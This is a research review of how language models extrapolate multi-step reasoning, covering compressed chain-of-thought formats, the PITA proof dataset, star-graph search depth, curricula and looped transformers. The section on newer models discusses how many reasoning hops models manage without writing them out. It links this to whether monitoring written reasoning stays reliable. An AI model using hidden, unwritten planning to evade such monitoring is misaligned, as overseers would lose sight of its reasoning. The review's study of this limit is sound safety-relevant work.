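In *Zipping the Thought*, Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) varied how much of its working a model writes out and tested every version on longer problems. Each problem is a set of shuffled sentences that each define one quantity in terms of another, and some of the quantities are irrelevant. The model has to follow the chain of additions, subtractions and multiplications to the last quantity. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so a random guess is right about 4 percent of the time.

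Suppose a chain starts at 1 and then applies × 3, × 4, × 2 and − 1. The table shows the calculations a model learns to write in each format. (12 × 2 is 24, which is 1 modulo 23.)

| Format | Written calculations |
|---|---|
| Full | 1 × 3 = 3; 3 × 4 = 12; 12 × 2 = 1; 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Composed, two operations per step | 1 × 3 × 4 = 12; 12 × 2 − 1 = 0 |
| Skipped, two operations per step | 3 × 4 = 12; 1 − 1 = 0 |
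| Composed, four operations per step | 1 × 3 × 4 × 2 − 1 = 0 |
| Skipped, four operations per step | 1 − 1 = 0 |

Matsutani and colleagues call the skipped format "implicit" chain of thought, but it is an abbreviated written chain. With two operations per step, it still shows every intermediate value (3, 12, 1 and 0) and omits only the operations that produced the 3 and the 1. With four per step, the 3 and the 12 disappear as well. Results for this format therefore shouldn't be taken as results for continuous thoughts or loops.

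The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on chains of 8, 16 and 24 operations, then tested them on ten lengths from 32 to 104. At every model size, formats that packed more operations into a step needed more training to reach the same accuracy. This makes sense because larger steps have more variants to learn and each chain provides fewer examples of them. Three kinds of operation can form nine different pairs and 81 different sequences of four, and a chain of 24 operations contains 24 single-operation steps but only six four-operation steps.

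Most of the accuracies appear only in charts. The exception is a check on two models with about three billion parameters each, which gives the following percentages without stating the step size or the amount of training data:

| Model | Format | 32 operations | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Full | 99.8 | 96.6 | 94.5 |
| | Composed | 99.9 | 97.7 | 92.3 |
| | Skipped | 99.9 | 97.6 | 87.6 |
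| Llama-3.2-3B | Full | 100.0 | 99.6 | 79.1 |
| | Composed | 100.0 | 98.2 | 90.5 |
| | Skipped | 99.0 | 96.5 | 81.6 |

At 32 operations, the formats performed almost equally. At 96, they differed, and their ranking was different for each model. Full steps did best with Qwen and worst with Llama, so writing more didn't reliably improve extrapolation. Only Qwen's full version declined about as slowly from 64 to 96 operations as a constant error rate per operation would predict.

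Matsutani and colleagues also tested the effect of training data by comparing one pass through 384,000 problems with 64 passes through 6,000, which takes the same computation. Varied problems helped both compressed formats more than they helped full steps. With only 6,000 problems, repeating them improved the composed format but made the skipped format worse on longer chains, even where accuracy at the trained lengths stayed high. The researchers suggest that the skipped format is easier to memorise.

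The order of the steps also made a difference. In a "hierarchical" format, the model divides the chain into sections, works out a formula for each and then combines them. Models trained this way on 8 and 16 operations failed on 32, 64 and 128, while models that worked straight through the chain, forwards or backwards, extrapolated, though working backwards took more data. In theory, a latent model can save steps by combining sections, but a model that writes out its reasoning can't, because it still produces tokens one at a time and has to keep track of several unfinished results. Tree-shaped working didn't help Deng and colleagues' internalised model extrapolate either. It scored 95 percent on nine-digit multiplication but failed at eleven digits.

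### The odd and even test

The training chains all had an even number of operations, so a model that took them two at a time never had one left over. With five operations, it would take two, then two more, and have one left over, which never happens in the compressed training examples.

To find out what the models had learned, Matsutani and colleagues took those trained on two-operation steps and tested them on chains of every length from 25 to 104. Both the composed and the skipped versions solved the longer chains of even length but failed on those of odd length.

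The models can solve a chain of 50 operations but not one of 51, which is a much sharper result than a gradual decline with length. Length, position in the text and accumulated error can't explain the difference, because they are nearly the same for both chains. The models also hadn't just memorised how to handle multiples of eight, the only lengths in training, because they solved other even lengths.

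The models had therefore learned a repeating procedure that extrapolated well, but each repetition applied a pair of operations. This would not have been visible on the usual test lengths of 32, 40, 48 and so on, because they are all even. A model that can apply one operation at a time would get the same score on them as a model that can only apply two at a time.

The failure doesn't prove that the models couldn't calculate a single operation. In the skipped format, each line shows one operation with its input and result. But in training, the models never saw such a line follow from the previous one without something skipped in between. They may have failed only because they didn't know how to finish.

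### Reinforcement learning on short odd chains

Matsutani and colleagues then trained the models with reinforcement learning on chains of 9, 11, 13 and 15 operations. Each model wrote several attempts at each problem and got a reward for those with the right final answer, but nobody showed it how to handle the leftover operation. Before this training, the models were close to chance on chains with an odd number of operations from 25 to 103. Afterwards they could solve many of them, although all the new practice problems were shorter than the longest chains they had already trained on.

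The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning breaks compressed steps into their parts. Their sample outputs support this for Qwen, which kept taking two operations at a time and wrote the last one separately, as 10 + 2 = 12. Llama's composed version instead wrote the last step as 10 × 1 + 2 = 12, adding a multiplication by 1 that wasn't in the problem. This turns an odd chain into an even one, so the model never has to split a pair. Both models get the right answer at any odd length, so the difference is visible only in their written working.

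Output length rose sharply when the rewards began to improve and then fell again, which didn't happen when the researchers trained on even chains instead. They suggest that the models first wrote out every operation separately, then went back to handling operations in pairs, with a single step for the one left over. The skipped versions began to improve sooner than the composed ones, perhaps because they were already familiar with lines containing one operation.

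A model fine-tuned on answers alone gained nothing from the same reinforcement learning. With only 23 possible answers, it would have earned some rewards by luck, but those guesses gave it no method to build on. This model answers directly, so the result doesn't show how latent reasoning would compare. The study includes no continuous-thought models, and the researchers list looped transformers among the designs they didn't test.

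Reinforcement learning can also fail entirely unless it starts with short problems. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to multiply numbers of a single length, rewarding it only when the whole product was correct. Training on three- or four-digit numbers raised accuracy above 90 percent within 100 steps, and accuracy also improved on neighbouring lengths. When training started with five-digit numbers, accuracy was still zero after 1,000 steps.

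## When do pretrained models extrapolate better by writing out their steps?

Operation chains suit written reasoning because each line follows from the one before. Two 2026 studies tested pretrained models on harder problems, and their results seem to conflict. In one, models that wrote out proofs did far worse on the deepest problems than models that answered straight away. In the other, fine-tuned models that had to answer straight away could not learn a search of more than five steps, while models that wrote out the search managed twenty steps.

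The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because "deep" means something different in each. In the first, a deep problem has a long written proof, even if there is a quicker way to the answer, while in the second there is no quicker way. Writing out the steps helps when the answer depends on many of them and each is short and easy to write. It can hurt when a model could skip the steps and writing them out takes thousands of tokens.

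### True or false, with or without a proof

*Boule or Baguette* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) introduces PITA, a dataset of over 23 million statements in propositional logic, which joins simple claims with "and", "or" and "implies". A statement counts as true if it holds no matter which of its claims are true. For example, "p implies (p or q)" is true, but "p implies q" is false because p could be true while q is false.

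Each statement comes with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The program that generates the proofs follows one approach to the end and backs up if it fails. Unlike the solutions in ProsQA, the written proofs include this search, with its failed attempts. For a false statement, every attempt fails, and the proof ends when there is nothing left to try.

Tong and colleagues fine-tuned models from the Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Some learned to write the proof before the verdict, and others learned to give only the verdict. The training statements had proofs up to the median length for their type, and the test statements had longer ones. Both kinds did well on new statements whose proofs were within the trained length range.

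The dataset has four splits, which differ in depth and breadth. Depth is the number of distinct proof states between the statement and the verdict, including those in dead ends. Breadth is the number of different statements with a given number of basic symbols. Renaming the variables doesn't make a new statement, and neither does regrouping or reordering a string of "ands" or "ors".

| Split | Typical statement | Statements | Shape |
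|---|---|---|---|
| Full | p implies (p or q) | 3.6 million | Broadest, shallow |
| Imply | p implies (q implies p) | 11 million | Broad, shallow |
| Or | p implies (q or r or p or s) | 8.7 million | Narrowest |
| Pigeonhole | If these pigeons go in these holes, two of them share one | 51,000 | Narrow, deepest |

The pigeonhole principle is that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. In PITA, each pigeon can use only some of the holes, and the statement lists only some of the possible clashes, so the statement can be false. Proofs of such statements can grow exponentially with the number of pigeons and holes.

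### Written proofs win on two splits and lose on two

The table gives Qwen2.5-Coder's average accuracy, in percent, on the statements with longer proofs. The pigeonhole row is for the 7-billion-parameter model, the largest the researchers could train on that split, and the other rows are for the 32-billion-parameter model. Balanced accuracy gives true and false statements equal weight. It is a range for the models that write out their steps because the records don't show which unfinished runs were on true statements.

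| Split | Direct | Written | Written runs with no verdict | Direct, balanced | Written, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 78.6 | 88.3 | 2.3 | 79.7 | 87.9–88.9 |
| Imply | 34.8 | 76.4 | 1.9 | 59.1 | 66.6–69.6 |
| Or | 100.0 | 96.6 | 3.0 | 100.0 | 96.2–97.1 |
| Pigeonhole | 83.4 | 36.6 | 49.4 | 90.5 | 33.8–59.4 |

Written proofs helped on the two broad splits and hurt on the two narrow ones. Tong and colleagues found the largest gap, about 50 points, for the 7-billion-parameter model on pigeonhole statements. The Gemma and Llama models showed the same pattern. The direct model leads by only about three points on the Or split, so the evidence against written proofs comes mostly from the pigeonhole statements.

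Tong and colleagues also tested whether the benefit comes only from seeing proofs in training, as it seemed to on ProsQA. They made two copies of models that had already learned to write proofs, then kept training one on proofs and trained the other to give the verdict immediately. With 7-billion-parameter models, the proof-writing copies had higher median scores on Full (82 percent against 69) and Imply (57 against 30) and a slightly lower one on Or. On pigeonholes, a 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 2 percent with proofs and 48 without. Writing proofs at test time therefore contributes to the advantage on the broad splits, beyond any benefit from seeing them in training.

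### A change in the share of true statements

A proof search can stop as soon as it succeeds, but it has to try every option to show that a statement is false. Statements with long proofs are therefore more often false. On the Imply split, 99.0 percent of the training statements were true, compared with 14.3 percent of the test statements.

A model that had learned only to answer "true" to nearly everything would do very well in training and very badly on the test. The direct model behaved somewhat like this. It correctly labelled 91 percent of the true test statements but only 27 percent of the false ones. A rule that always answered "false" would have scored 85.7 percent, better than either model. The written model still leads on Imply when true and false statements count equally, but by 7 to 11 points instead of 42, so most of the raw gap reflects the change in labels.

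The pigeonhole result holds after the same correction. True statements made up 39.6 percent of the training set but 13.2 percent of the test set. When the two classes count equally, the direct model's accuracy rises, and the best possible accuracy for the model that writes out its steps is still about 31 points lower.

### Proofs that never end

About half the written runs on the pigeonhole split produced no verdict. The researchers stopped a run when it reached the model's limit of 32,000 tokens and counted it as wrong. In one example, the model reproduced the correct proof for several thousand tokens, then labelled a state 100 instead of 59. After that it diverged from the proof and never finished, although the correct proof would have fitted well within the limit. The model seems to have mostly learned the procedure but lost track of which step it was on.

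Unfinished runs explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it. The written model finished 50.6 percent of its runs and was right in 36.6 percent of all runs, so its accuracy on finished runs was about 72 percent, still below the direct model's 83.4. If the unfinished runs would have been right just as often, they account for about three quarters of the gap. Tong and colleagues suggest that written proofs reduce wrong verdicts. On this split, the written model's wrong verdicts are slightly rarer as a share of all runs (14 percent against the direct model's 17), but they make up a larger share of the runs that end in a verdict.

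### Right verdicts from wrong proofs

A correct verdict doesn't show that the model searched correctly. Tong and colleagues took one 7-billion-parameter model per split and used Lean to check the proofs it wrote for 100 of the longer problems.

| Split | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts whose written search also passed the checks | "True" verdicts with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 86% | 84% | 19 of 29 |
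| Imply | 59% | 39% | 1 of 37 |
| Or | 95% | 91% | 32 of 32 |
| Pigeonhole | 48% | 63% | 0 of 15 |

Written proofs appeared to help most on Imply, but most of the correct verdicts there followed a search that contained an error, and only one of the model's 37 attempts to prove a statement true was valid. Writing out a proof may still have helped, for example by making the model less likely to default to "true". But the advantage on Imply is poor evidence that the model had learned a proof procedure that works at greater lengths, and the results on Full and Or are much better evidence.

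Lean is less helpful when a statement is false. It can confirm that each written step is legal, but the model is justified in answering "false" only if it has tried every option, and Lean's checks don't show whether it has.

### How deep are the deep problems?

On the two narrow splits, a direct model may be able to avoid the search. For a statement in the Or split, the model only has to check whether the symbol on the left appears in the list on the right. The written proof handles one "or" at a time, so a longer list means a deeper proof, but attention can compare the symbol with every item in the list at once. The direct model could therefore have reached its perfect score without a hidden twenty-step search.

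The pigeonhole statements have a less obvious weakness: all 51,000 come from 36 sets of conditions, with the brackets arranged in every possible way. Moving the brackets within a string of "ands" or "ors" can change the length of the proof, but not whether the statement is true. So a direct model could do well by learning which of the 36 are true, as long as most of them appear in training with at least one short proof. Researchers could test this by keeping whole sets of conditions out of training. Until then, the direct models' 83 percent is weak evidence that they can solve in one pass problems that the models writing out their steps failed to solve in thousands of tokens.

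### A small model of the same trade-off

Tong and colleagues also found the trade-off in a much simpler task, transitive inference, where if A leads to B and B leads to C, then A leads to C. Their version has several separate chains of symbols, all the same length. The model learns from pairs of symbols up to some distance apart in a chain, then must judge pairs that are farther apart. A direct model is given only the pair, while a model that writes out its steps first lists all the other symbols in the second symbol's chain. Both are one-layer transformers with no positional encoding.

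With more chains, the direct model's accuracy on distant pairs fell roughly as 1/B². The written model's accuracy hardly changed, and a chain of six symbols, A to F, shows why. If the question is about A and F, the model gets those two letters followed by the list A, B, C, D, E. If it is about A and B, the list is A, C, D, E, F. Both inputs contain A twice and the other five letters once. Attention in the trained models was nearly uniform, and without positional encoding the order of the earlier symbols makes no difference, so a model that gets the nearby pair right will also get the distant pair right.

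Longer chains hurt the written model more. The only sign that two symbols share a chain is that the first one appears twice, and this gets harder to detect as the list grows. If each symbol is a random vector whose entries have variance 1, then the average of L different symbols has variance

1/L

while an average in which one symbol appears twice has variance

(L + 2)/L²

The second is larger by a factor of 1 + 2/L, which is 20 percent for ten symbols and 2 percent for a hundred. Wider vectors give the model more entries for detecting the difference, but the width must grow with the square of the list's length. Doubling the width therefore lets a written model handle chains about 1.4 times as long, whereas a direct model can handle chains twice as long.

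The analysis explains less about PITA than the resemblance suggests. The "no" pairs always come from different chains, so the model only has to learn which symbols belong together, without following links or tracking their direction. The result about chain length concerns how well a model can fit its training pairs, not how well it extrapolates. The theory also assumes that the list is already correct, so it doesn't cover runs that never finish. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the language models may use different mechanisms.

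### How far can a model search in one pass?

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) chose a search task with no obvious shortcut. Each graph is a star, with spokes of equal length around a centre. The model gets the edges in random order, along with the centre and the tip of one spoke, and has to name the first node on the way to that tip. Because the spokes are equally long and the node numbers change from graph to graph, the model can't use length as a cue or memorise anything useful. The simplest method is to start at the tip and trace the spoke back to the centre.

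Each model trained on graphs of a single depth, with only the correct first node as the target. This is harsher than most training, because a model that traces four steps out of five gets no credit and has no shallower problems to learn from.

To compare graphs with different numbers of spokes, they corrected accuracy for guessing. With k spokes,

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

so guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. A model passes at a given depth if it clearly beats guessing on at least one of five spoke counts: 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10. Passing therefore doesn't imply high accuracy.

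| Model | How it learned the task | Training examples | Greatest depth passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | From scratch | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuning | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Fine-tuning | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuning | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuning | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | Three solved examples in the prompt | None | 7 |

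Larger models handled extra spokes much better but improved little on deeper problems. Giving the small transformer two or four times as many layers didn't help either.

The exact ceilings are less certain than they look in the table. At five steps, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on graphs with four or five spokes but no better than chance on those with two, three or ten. GPT-4o solved every spoke count except four. Two spokes should be no harder than five, so whether a model learns the method near its limit seems to depend partly on luck in training. The larger models also had few training examples. More runs or more data might raise some of these ceilings, and Xu and colleagues don't rule out an effect of data for the closed models.

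### Finding a procedure and carrying it out

A model can fail on deep graphs because it never learned the search procedure, or because it learned the procedure but can't carry it out to the required depth. Xu and colleagues distinguished these two causes by testing their fine-tuned models at depths that weren't in the training data.

After training only on five-step graphs, Qwen3-32B beat guessing on eight-step graphs. GPT-4o did so four steps beyond its training depth of five, which would be nine, although the paper's abstract gives eight as the maximum. Models trained directly on graphs of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. So the models could carry out at least some of the search at those depths, but they failed to learn how to search when trained on them directly.

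The training curves fit this account. A model first learns to name any neighbour of the centre, which raises its accuracy to 1/k. Its accuracy then either jumps abruptly to near-perfect or stays at 1/k. When the small transformer stays at 1/k, it starts memorising its training graphs. Training at a single fixed depth provides no intermediate step to learn from.

Skill at carrying out the procedure declined as the graphs got deeper. In many of the errors, the model chose a node on the correct spoke but too far from the centre. These made up 95 percent of all errors for Qwen2.5-7B, which seems to have traced back from the tip and run out of steps before it reached the first node. These errors pushed some scores well below chance, much as a ProsQA proof that stopped too early would.

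### What happens when the model writes the search down

When Xu and colleagues trained the models to write the route from the tip back towards the centre, all four Qwen models had a skill of at least 0.99 on twenty-step graphs, while the small transformer averaged 0.78. The Qwen models' training converged after about 20 updates.

The route is about as easy to write out as a trace can be. Each step is one node, and because the model works backwards from the tip, it has only one unvisited neighbour to move to. Cheng and Zhang's model that writes out its steps learned proofs that run forwards, and it might have done much better on deeper graphs if it had learned to write them backwards.

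But the models had trained on written routes of that length, so this doesn't test extrapolation. It shows that writing the steps makes the procedure easy to find, and leaves open whether a model trained on five written steps could write twenty.

Xu and colleagues also trained the small transformer with internalised chain of thought. On graphs with two spokes, this increased the number of steps it could do in a single pass from three to six. With three or more spokes, it could do no more than three. They attribute this limit to the model's small size, but other training methods have enabled small models to do many more steps.

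### The ceiling depends on the training

Saparov and colleagues had already trained six-layer transformers from scratch to search up to 20 steps ahead in one pass, with nearly perfect accuracy. Their training data contained equal numbers of problems at every depth, so a model could learn to search one or two steps and build on that. A limit of three to five steps therefore can't come from the transformer architecture.

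They also found that each node's hidden state records which other nodes it can reach. Attention combines these records at each layer, so the distance covered can double each time. Although this method could go much deeper, a model trained on depths up to 12 worked at 13 and 14 but no further. It had more layers than it needed, so training never pushed it to combine the largest available sets of reachable nodes.

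Pretrained models can learn to look many more steps ahead when the depth increases gradually during training. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B on proofs in which it had to choose the next step without writing anything first. They raised the maximum lookahead by eight steps whenever the model reached 98 percent accuracy. It eventually scored 98 percent on problems with lookaheads from 1 to 256 steps. The model has far fewer than 256 layers, but it could look that far ahead if each layer doubled the distance.

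Much of this improvement seems to come from mixing easy and hard problems. When Huang, Nickell and colleagues trained the same model on the full range of depths from the start, instead of increasing depth gradually, it still reached 98 percent accuracy for lookaheads up to 128, though it needed about twice the computation. The mixture failed only at 256, where accuracy levelled off at about 45 percent. By comparison, Xu and colleagues' models, most at least ten times larger, failed at six steps when every training problem had the same depth.

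*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect such an effect. In the paper's simplified transformer, L layers can handle graphs up to 3^L hops across. The model learns the general method from training graphs within that range, but larger ones lead it to learn a shortcut based on node degrees. Standard transformers also learned the general method when trained only on graphs within their range. Xu and colleagues' graphs were presumably within their models' range, so their failure is slightly different, but in both cases models learn the wrong thing or nothing from problems that are too hard. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can learn a written depth-first search from a suitable curriculum, and that each further layer can double how far the model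 looks ahead before every move.

The lookahead these models can learn may still have a limit. Progress slowed as Huang, Nickell and colleagues kept training, and the best-fitting curves level off at lookaheads of about 51, 82 and 235 for Pythia models with 0.4, 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. For Qwen3-0.6B, the curve levels off at about 324 when training starts from pretrained weights and 120 when it starts from random ones. These limits are projections, and the largest Pythia model had reached only 133. But they suggest that scale and pretraining help, contrary to what Saparov and colleagues found with small models trained from scratch.

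### Newer models

Nobody appears to have tested models released since GPT-5.4 on star graphs, but questions that chain several facts together provide some evidence. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 percent of two-fact questions and 34 percent of three-fact questions without writing any reasoning.

GPT-6 Astra seems to manage more hops without writing out its steps. In a LessWrong post, Subramani reports trying 24 questions on it with reasoning turned off and puts its limit at roughly four or five hops, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one series of questions, the model had to identify the inventor honoured by a city's airport, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra was always right when the question named the city. It was right 70 percent of the time when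 it had to identify the city from a river, and 20 percent when it also had to identify the river from Albert Einstein's birthplace. Sol scored 30 percent on the easiest version and zero on the hardest. The test was informal, and some hops rely on more obscure facts than others.

Another approach is to take tasks that a model completes half the time without writing out its steps, and measure how long they take a person. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that this time horizon has grown slowly, and that most of the progress since GPT-4 has come from written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, which the earlier trend would not have reached for years, and found clear gains on tasks that need serial steps.

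However, Astra may not be a plain single-pass model. Fortune (2026) reports that it repeats some of its layers, though OpenAI researchers said they had limited the repetition. Its results therefore don't show that an ordinary transformer's ceiling has risen. They still matter for Xu and colleagues' suggestion that shallow hidden planning makes it safer to rely on monitoring a model's written reasoning.

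### Why the two studies point in different directions

| | PITA, narrow splits | Star graphs |
|---|---|---|
| What depth counts | States in the written proof, dead ends included | Steps from the tip back to the centre |
| Can a direct answer skip the steps? | Yes on Or, possibly on pigeonhole | Apparently not |
| What the model writes | Up to thousands of tokens, restating the problem at each step | One node per step |
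| Were written answers longer than in training? | Yes | No |
| Scoring | True or false, with unfinished runs counted as wrong | First node, corrected for guessing |

The third and fourth rows probably account for most of the difference in how written reasoning performed. A pigeonhole proof gives the model thousands of chances to lose its place, at lengths it has never written before, while a twenty-step route on a star graph gives it about twenty, at a familiar length. The second row helps explain why the direct models do well on the narrow PITA splits, where the answer may not need the search, and badly on star graphs, where it does.

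The scoring method matters less. The direct model's balanced accuracy of 90.5 percent on pigeonholes corresponds to a skill of 0.81 after correcting for guessing, which would easily pass Xu and colleagues' test. The model that writes out its steps would have a skill of at most 0.19.

A fairer comparison would train both kinds of model on the same star graphs. Models that answer directly would train on a mixture of depths from one to ten, to give them a reasonable chance of learning to search, while models that write out their steps would learn to write routes backward. Testing both at twenty and forty steps would show which kind can extend a procedure it has learned to greater depths.

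## Can a latent model solve harder problems by running longer?

A written chain of thought can grow with the problem, but the experimenter usually sets how many loops or latent thoughts a latent model gets. Raising that number after training can help a lot. One looped transformer learned to follow chains of up to 16 facts, and with extra loops it followed chains of 24. Extra loops help only up to a point, after which accuracy often falls. Two runs of the same training can also differ widely in how far they extrapolate.

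### Why budget and problem size have to vary together

A looped model that follows one edge per loop and always runs eight loops will fail at nine hops, even though its procedure is correct. We can distinguish it from a model that learned something narrower by testing every problem size at every number of loops. Each extra loop should let the edge-following model solve problems one hop longer. Extra loops shouldn't help a model that uses a shortcut based on node degrees, because the shortcut has no step to repeat.

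Chen ran this test on a small looped transformer that decides whether a path leads from one node to another. It trained on paths of one to five hops, with a random number of loops between five and eight. Because each node can attend only to itself and its neighbours, information travels at most one hop per loop. The results had this pattern, where chance is 50 percent:

| Path length | 4 loops | 6 loops | 8 loops | 12 loops | 20 loops |
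|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hops | Solved | Solved | Solved | Solved | Solved |
| 6 hops | Chance | Solved | Solved | Solved | Solved |
| 8 hops | Chance | Chance | Solved | Solved | Solved |
| 10 hops | Chance | Chance | Chance | Chance | Chance |

The number of loops limits the model on problems of up to eight hops. Testing it with only six loops would make it seem unable to solve problems beyond six hops. At ten hops, the model fails regardless of the number of loops, so that failure must have another cause.

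Budget tests on other latent models have been less complete. Cheng and Zhang varied the budget of their bottleneck model only from five thoughts to seven. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* tested models well beyond their training budgets, but on a fixed set of school maths problems. Coconut, trained with six thoughts, scored about the same with up to twelve, and a looped model's score stayed level from six loops to 64. PCCoT, which refines all its thoughts together over several rounds, fell from 54.1 percent at its usual three rounds to 42.8 percent at twelve. These averages don't show whether the extra computation would help on longer problems.

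A model can also fail on too small a budget for reasons that have little to do with its procedure. Cui and colleagues found that Coconut's performance collapses when it gets fewer thoughts than usual. It goes straight to an answer when it should write out the remaining steps as text, as it did earlier in training. When they kept examples from the earlier stages in the training data, the model wrote the remaining steps correctly.

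### Longer chains of stored facts

In most of the graph tasks so far, the model could look up the edges in its prompt. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested looped transformers on facts stored in their weights. For example, to complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a model has to recall that John Lennon performed the song and then that he married Yoko Ono.

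The synthetic version has 200 entities, ten relations and 2,000 facts. Each question gives a starting entity and a list of relations, and the model must name the entity at the end of the chain. The models loop a block of four layers. Training began with single facts and two-hop chains, and added another hop whenever the model reached 95 percent accuracy on new chains of the current length. It stopped when the model could no longer reach 95 percent, so each model had its own training depth.

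Some models always ran the same number of loops in training, while another ran a random number between two and eight.

| Loops in training | Longest chain learned | Longest chain reached with extra loops | Longest chain reached after training only on 12 hops or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 hops | 17 | 14 |
| 8 | 16 hops | 24 | 19 |
| Random, 2 to 8 | Over 19 hops | Well over 24 | 19 |

When the models ran only as many loops as in training, all of them struggled beyond their trained depth, so a test at that budget would have suggested that none could extrapolate. With extra loops, models that had trained with more than four loops could immediately extrapolate, but the others still couldn't. Ordinary transformers with 8, 16 or 24 separate layers didn't extrapolate at all.

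A model that learns longer chains also trains on longer ones, so the last column of the table compares models trained on the same data to isolate the effect of the loops. Models trained with eight loops still solved longer chains than those trained with six, but random loop counts did no better than a fixed eight. The advantage of random loop counts in the other columns therefore seems to come from helping the model learn longer chains during training.

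A model may need many more training loops to extrapolate than to do well on familiar problems. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026), accuracy on familiar problems levelled off at about two training loops, while accuracy on problems outside the training range kept improving up to about 36. Choosing the number of loops from familiar problems alone would therefore give far too few for extrapolation.

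On Kohli and colleagues' first dataset, models trained on chains of up to 40 hops seemed to do well at 80, a much more impressive result that turned out to be false. The researchers replaced hidden states with those from an unrelated question and found that the answer depended mostly on the last few relations in the list. Several entities could lead to the same one, so a long chain tended to end in the same place wherever it started. In the final version, no two entities lead to the same one through the same relation, so the model has to use the whole chain.

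### When extra loops do harm

Overthinking is a loss of accuracy when a recurrent model runs for more iterations than it needs. Kohli and colleagues tracked the model's margin, which is the score of the right answer minus that of the highest-scoring wrong one. At every chain length, the margin rose to a peak and then fell with further iterations, and the peak was lower for longer chains. Longer chains therefore need more iterations but have less margin to lose, which limits how much extra iterations can help.

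When the number of loops was randomized during training, the margin fell much more slowly, but running more than about 15 loops brought no further gains. Feeding the question back in at every loop had reduced overthinking in earlier looped networks, but it didn't solve the problem here.

A model could avoid some of the harm by stopping at the right moment. Geiping and colleagues' model stops when its predicted probabilities hardly change from one loop to the next. In Kohli and colleagues' experiments, this rule often stopped too early, because the probabilities can be steady while still spread over many answers. Their own rule, which also requires the probabilities to be concentrated on few answers, worked better.

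Training with random loop counts has a similar protective effect in ordinary language modelling. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) measured models' loss when predicting text (lower is better). A model always trained with two loops had a loss of 2.92 at two loops, but 4.06 and 3.43 at six loops in its two runs. For a model trained with one to six loops, the loss stayed almost flat from two loops to six. But its best loss was only 0.085 lower than its loss at one loop, so it tolerated extra loops but gained little from them.

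### A limit that moves with width

In Chen's grid, the model's limit of eight hops equals the largest number of loops it ran in training. Solving ten hops takes at least ten loops, but the depth embeddings that mark each loop were never trained past the eighth. This may explain why the model fails at ten hops.

Chen tested whether these untrained vectors caused the failure by replacing them with zeros, the last trained vector or fresh random values. Accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point, and the narrow model still couldn't solve ten hops. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* found the same gains from extra training loops with and without depth embeddings, so they don't necessarily prevent extrapolation elsewhere either.

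Wider models solved ten-hop problems, but no model solved twelve-hop ones. Accuracy on ten hops was at chance with hidden states of 128 numbers, 84 percent with 256, and between 88 and 100 percent in all five runs with 384. The narrow model's failure at ten hops therefore wasn't a limit of the architecture or of training on five hops.

The sharp diagonal in the grid comes from the rule that nodes attend only to their neighbours. Chen's other two tasks had no such rule, and accuracy on them fell more gradually. A model trained on true-or-false expressions nested up to eight levels deep still scored over 90 percent at 14 levels. Another model, trained to work out family relations from shuffled sentences with chains of two to five links, scored at least 66 percent at six and seven links but was close to chance at nine. On the family task, running more loops than in training neither helped nor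 hurt.

### Checking the answer at every loop

In Chen's graph task, scoring a looped model's answer after every loop during training eliminated the gain from extra width, though one might expect it to help the model learn better steps. The table shows results for models with 256-number hidden states, averaged over five runs.

| Share of training loss from scoring every loop | Average training accuracy over all loops | 12-hop accuracy after one loop | 10-hop accuracy with enough loops |
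|---|---|---|---|
| None (final answer only) | 87.6% | 50.0% | 84% |
| One tenth | 94.1% | 69.4% | 50% |
| All | 96.9% | 65.4% | 51% |

After one loop, no information can have crossed a 12-hop path, so a model that really searches has to guess. The third column shows that the models that were scored at every loop during training did much better than guessing, which means they were using a shortcut, perhaps based on the number of edges. Chen argues that such a shortcut is rewarded quickly on the early loops and takes up capacity that the real search would need. These models had higher training accuracy but extrapolated worse. Making them wider raised their training accuracy further but didn't change their eight-hop limit.

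Supervising intermediate steps can also help, if the model could have computed each target by that step. In *SIM-CoT*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Coconut on school maths problems. Accuracy improved as they added latent thoughts, up to four, but with five, training collapsed and accuracy fell to 12.5 percent. The thoughts had become nearly identical and contained numbers but almost no information about which operations to apply.

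Wei and colleagues' remedy was to add a second model, discarded after training, that tries to reproduce each written step from the corresponding thought. With it, training stayed stable at up to eight thoughts, and Coconut's accuracy with GPT-2 rose from 36.6 to 44.8 percent. Chen's extra loss penalizes the model for not producing the final answer before it can have worked it out, while Wei and colleagues train each thought to represent its own part of the solution. That probably explains why Chen's loss did harm and Wei's method helped, although the tasks and models also differ.

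### Why the useful range can have two ends

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, explain mathematically why a model can fail with either too few or too many loops. Their simplified model determines whether a path connects each pair of nodes in an undirected graph with N nodes.

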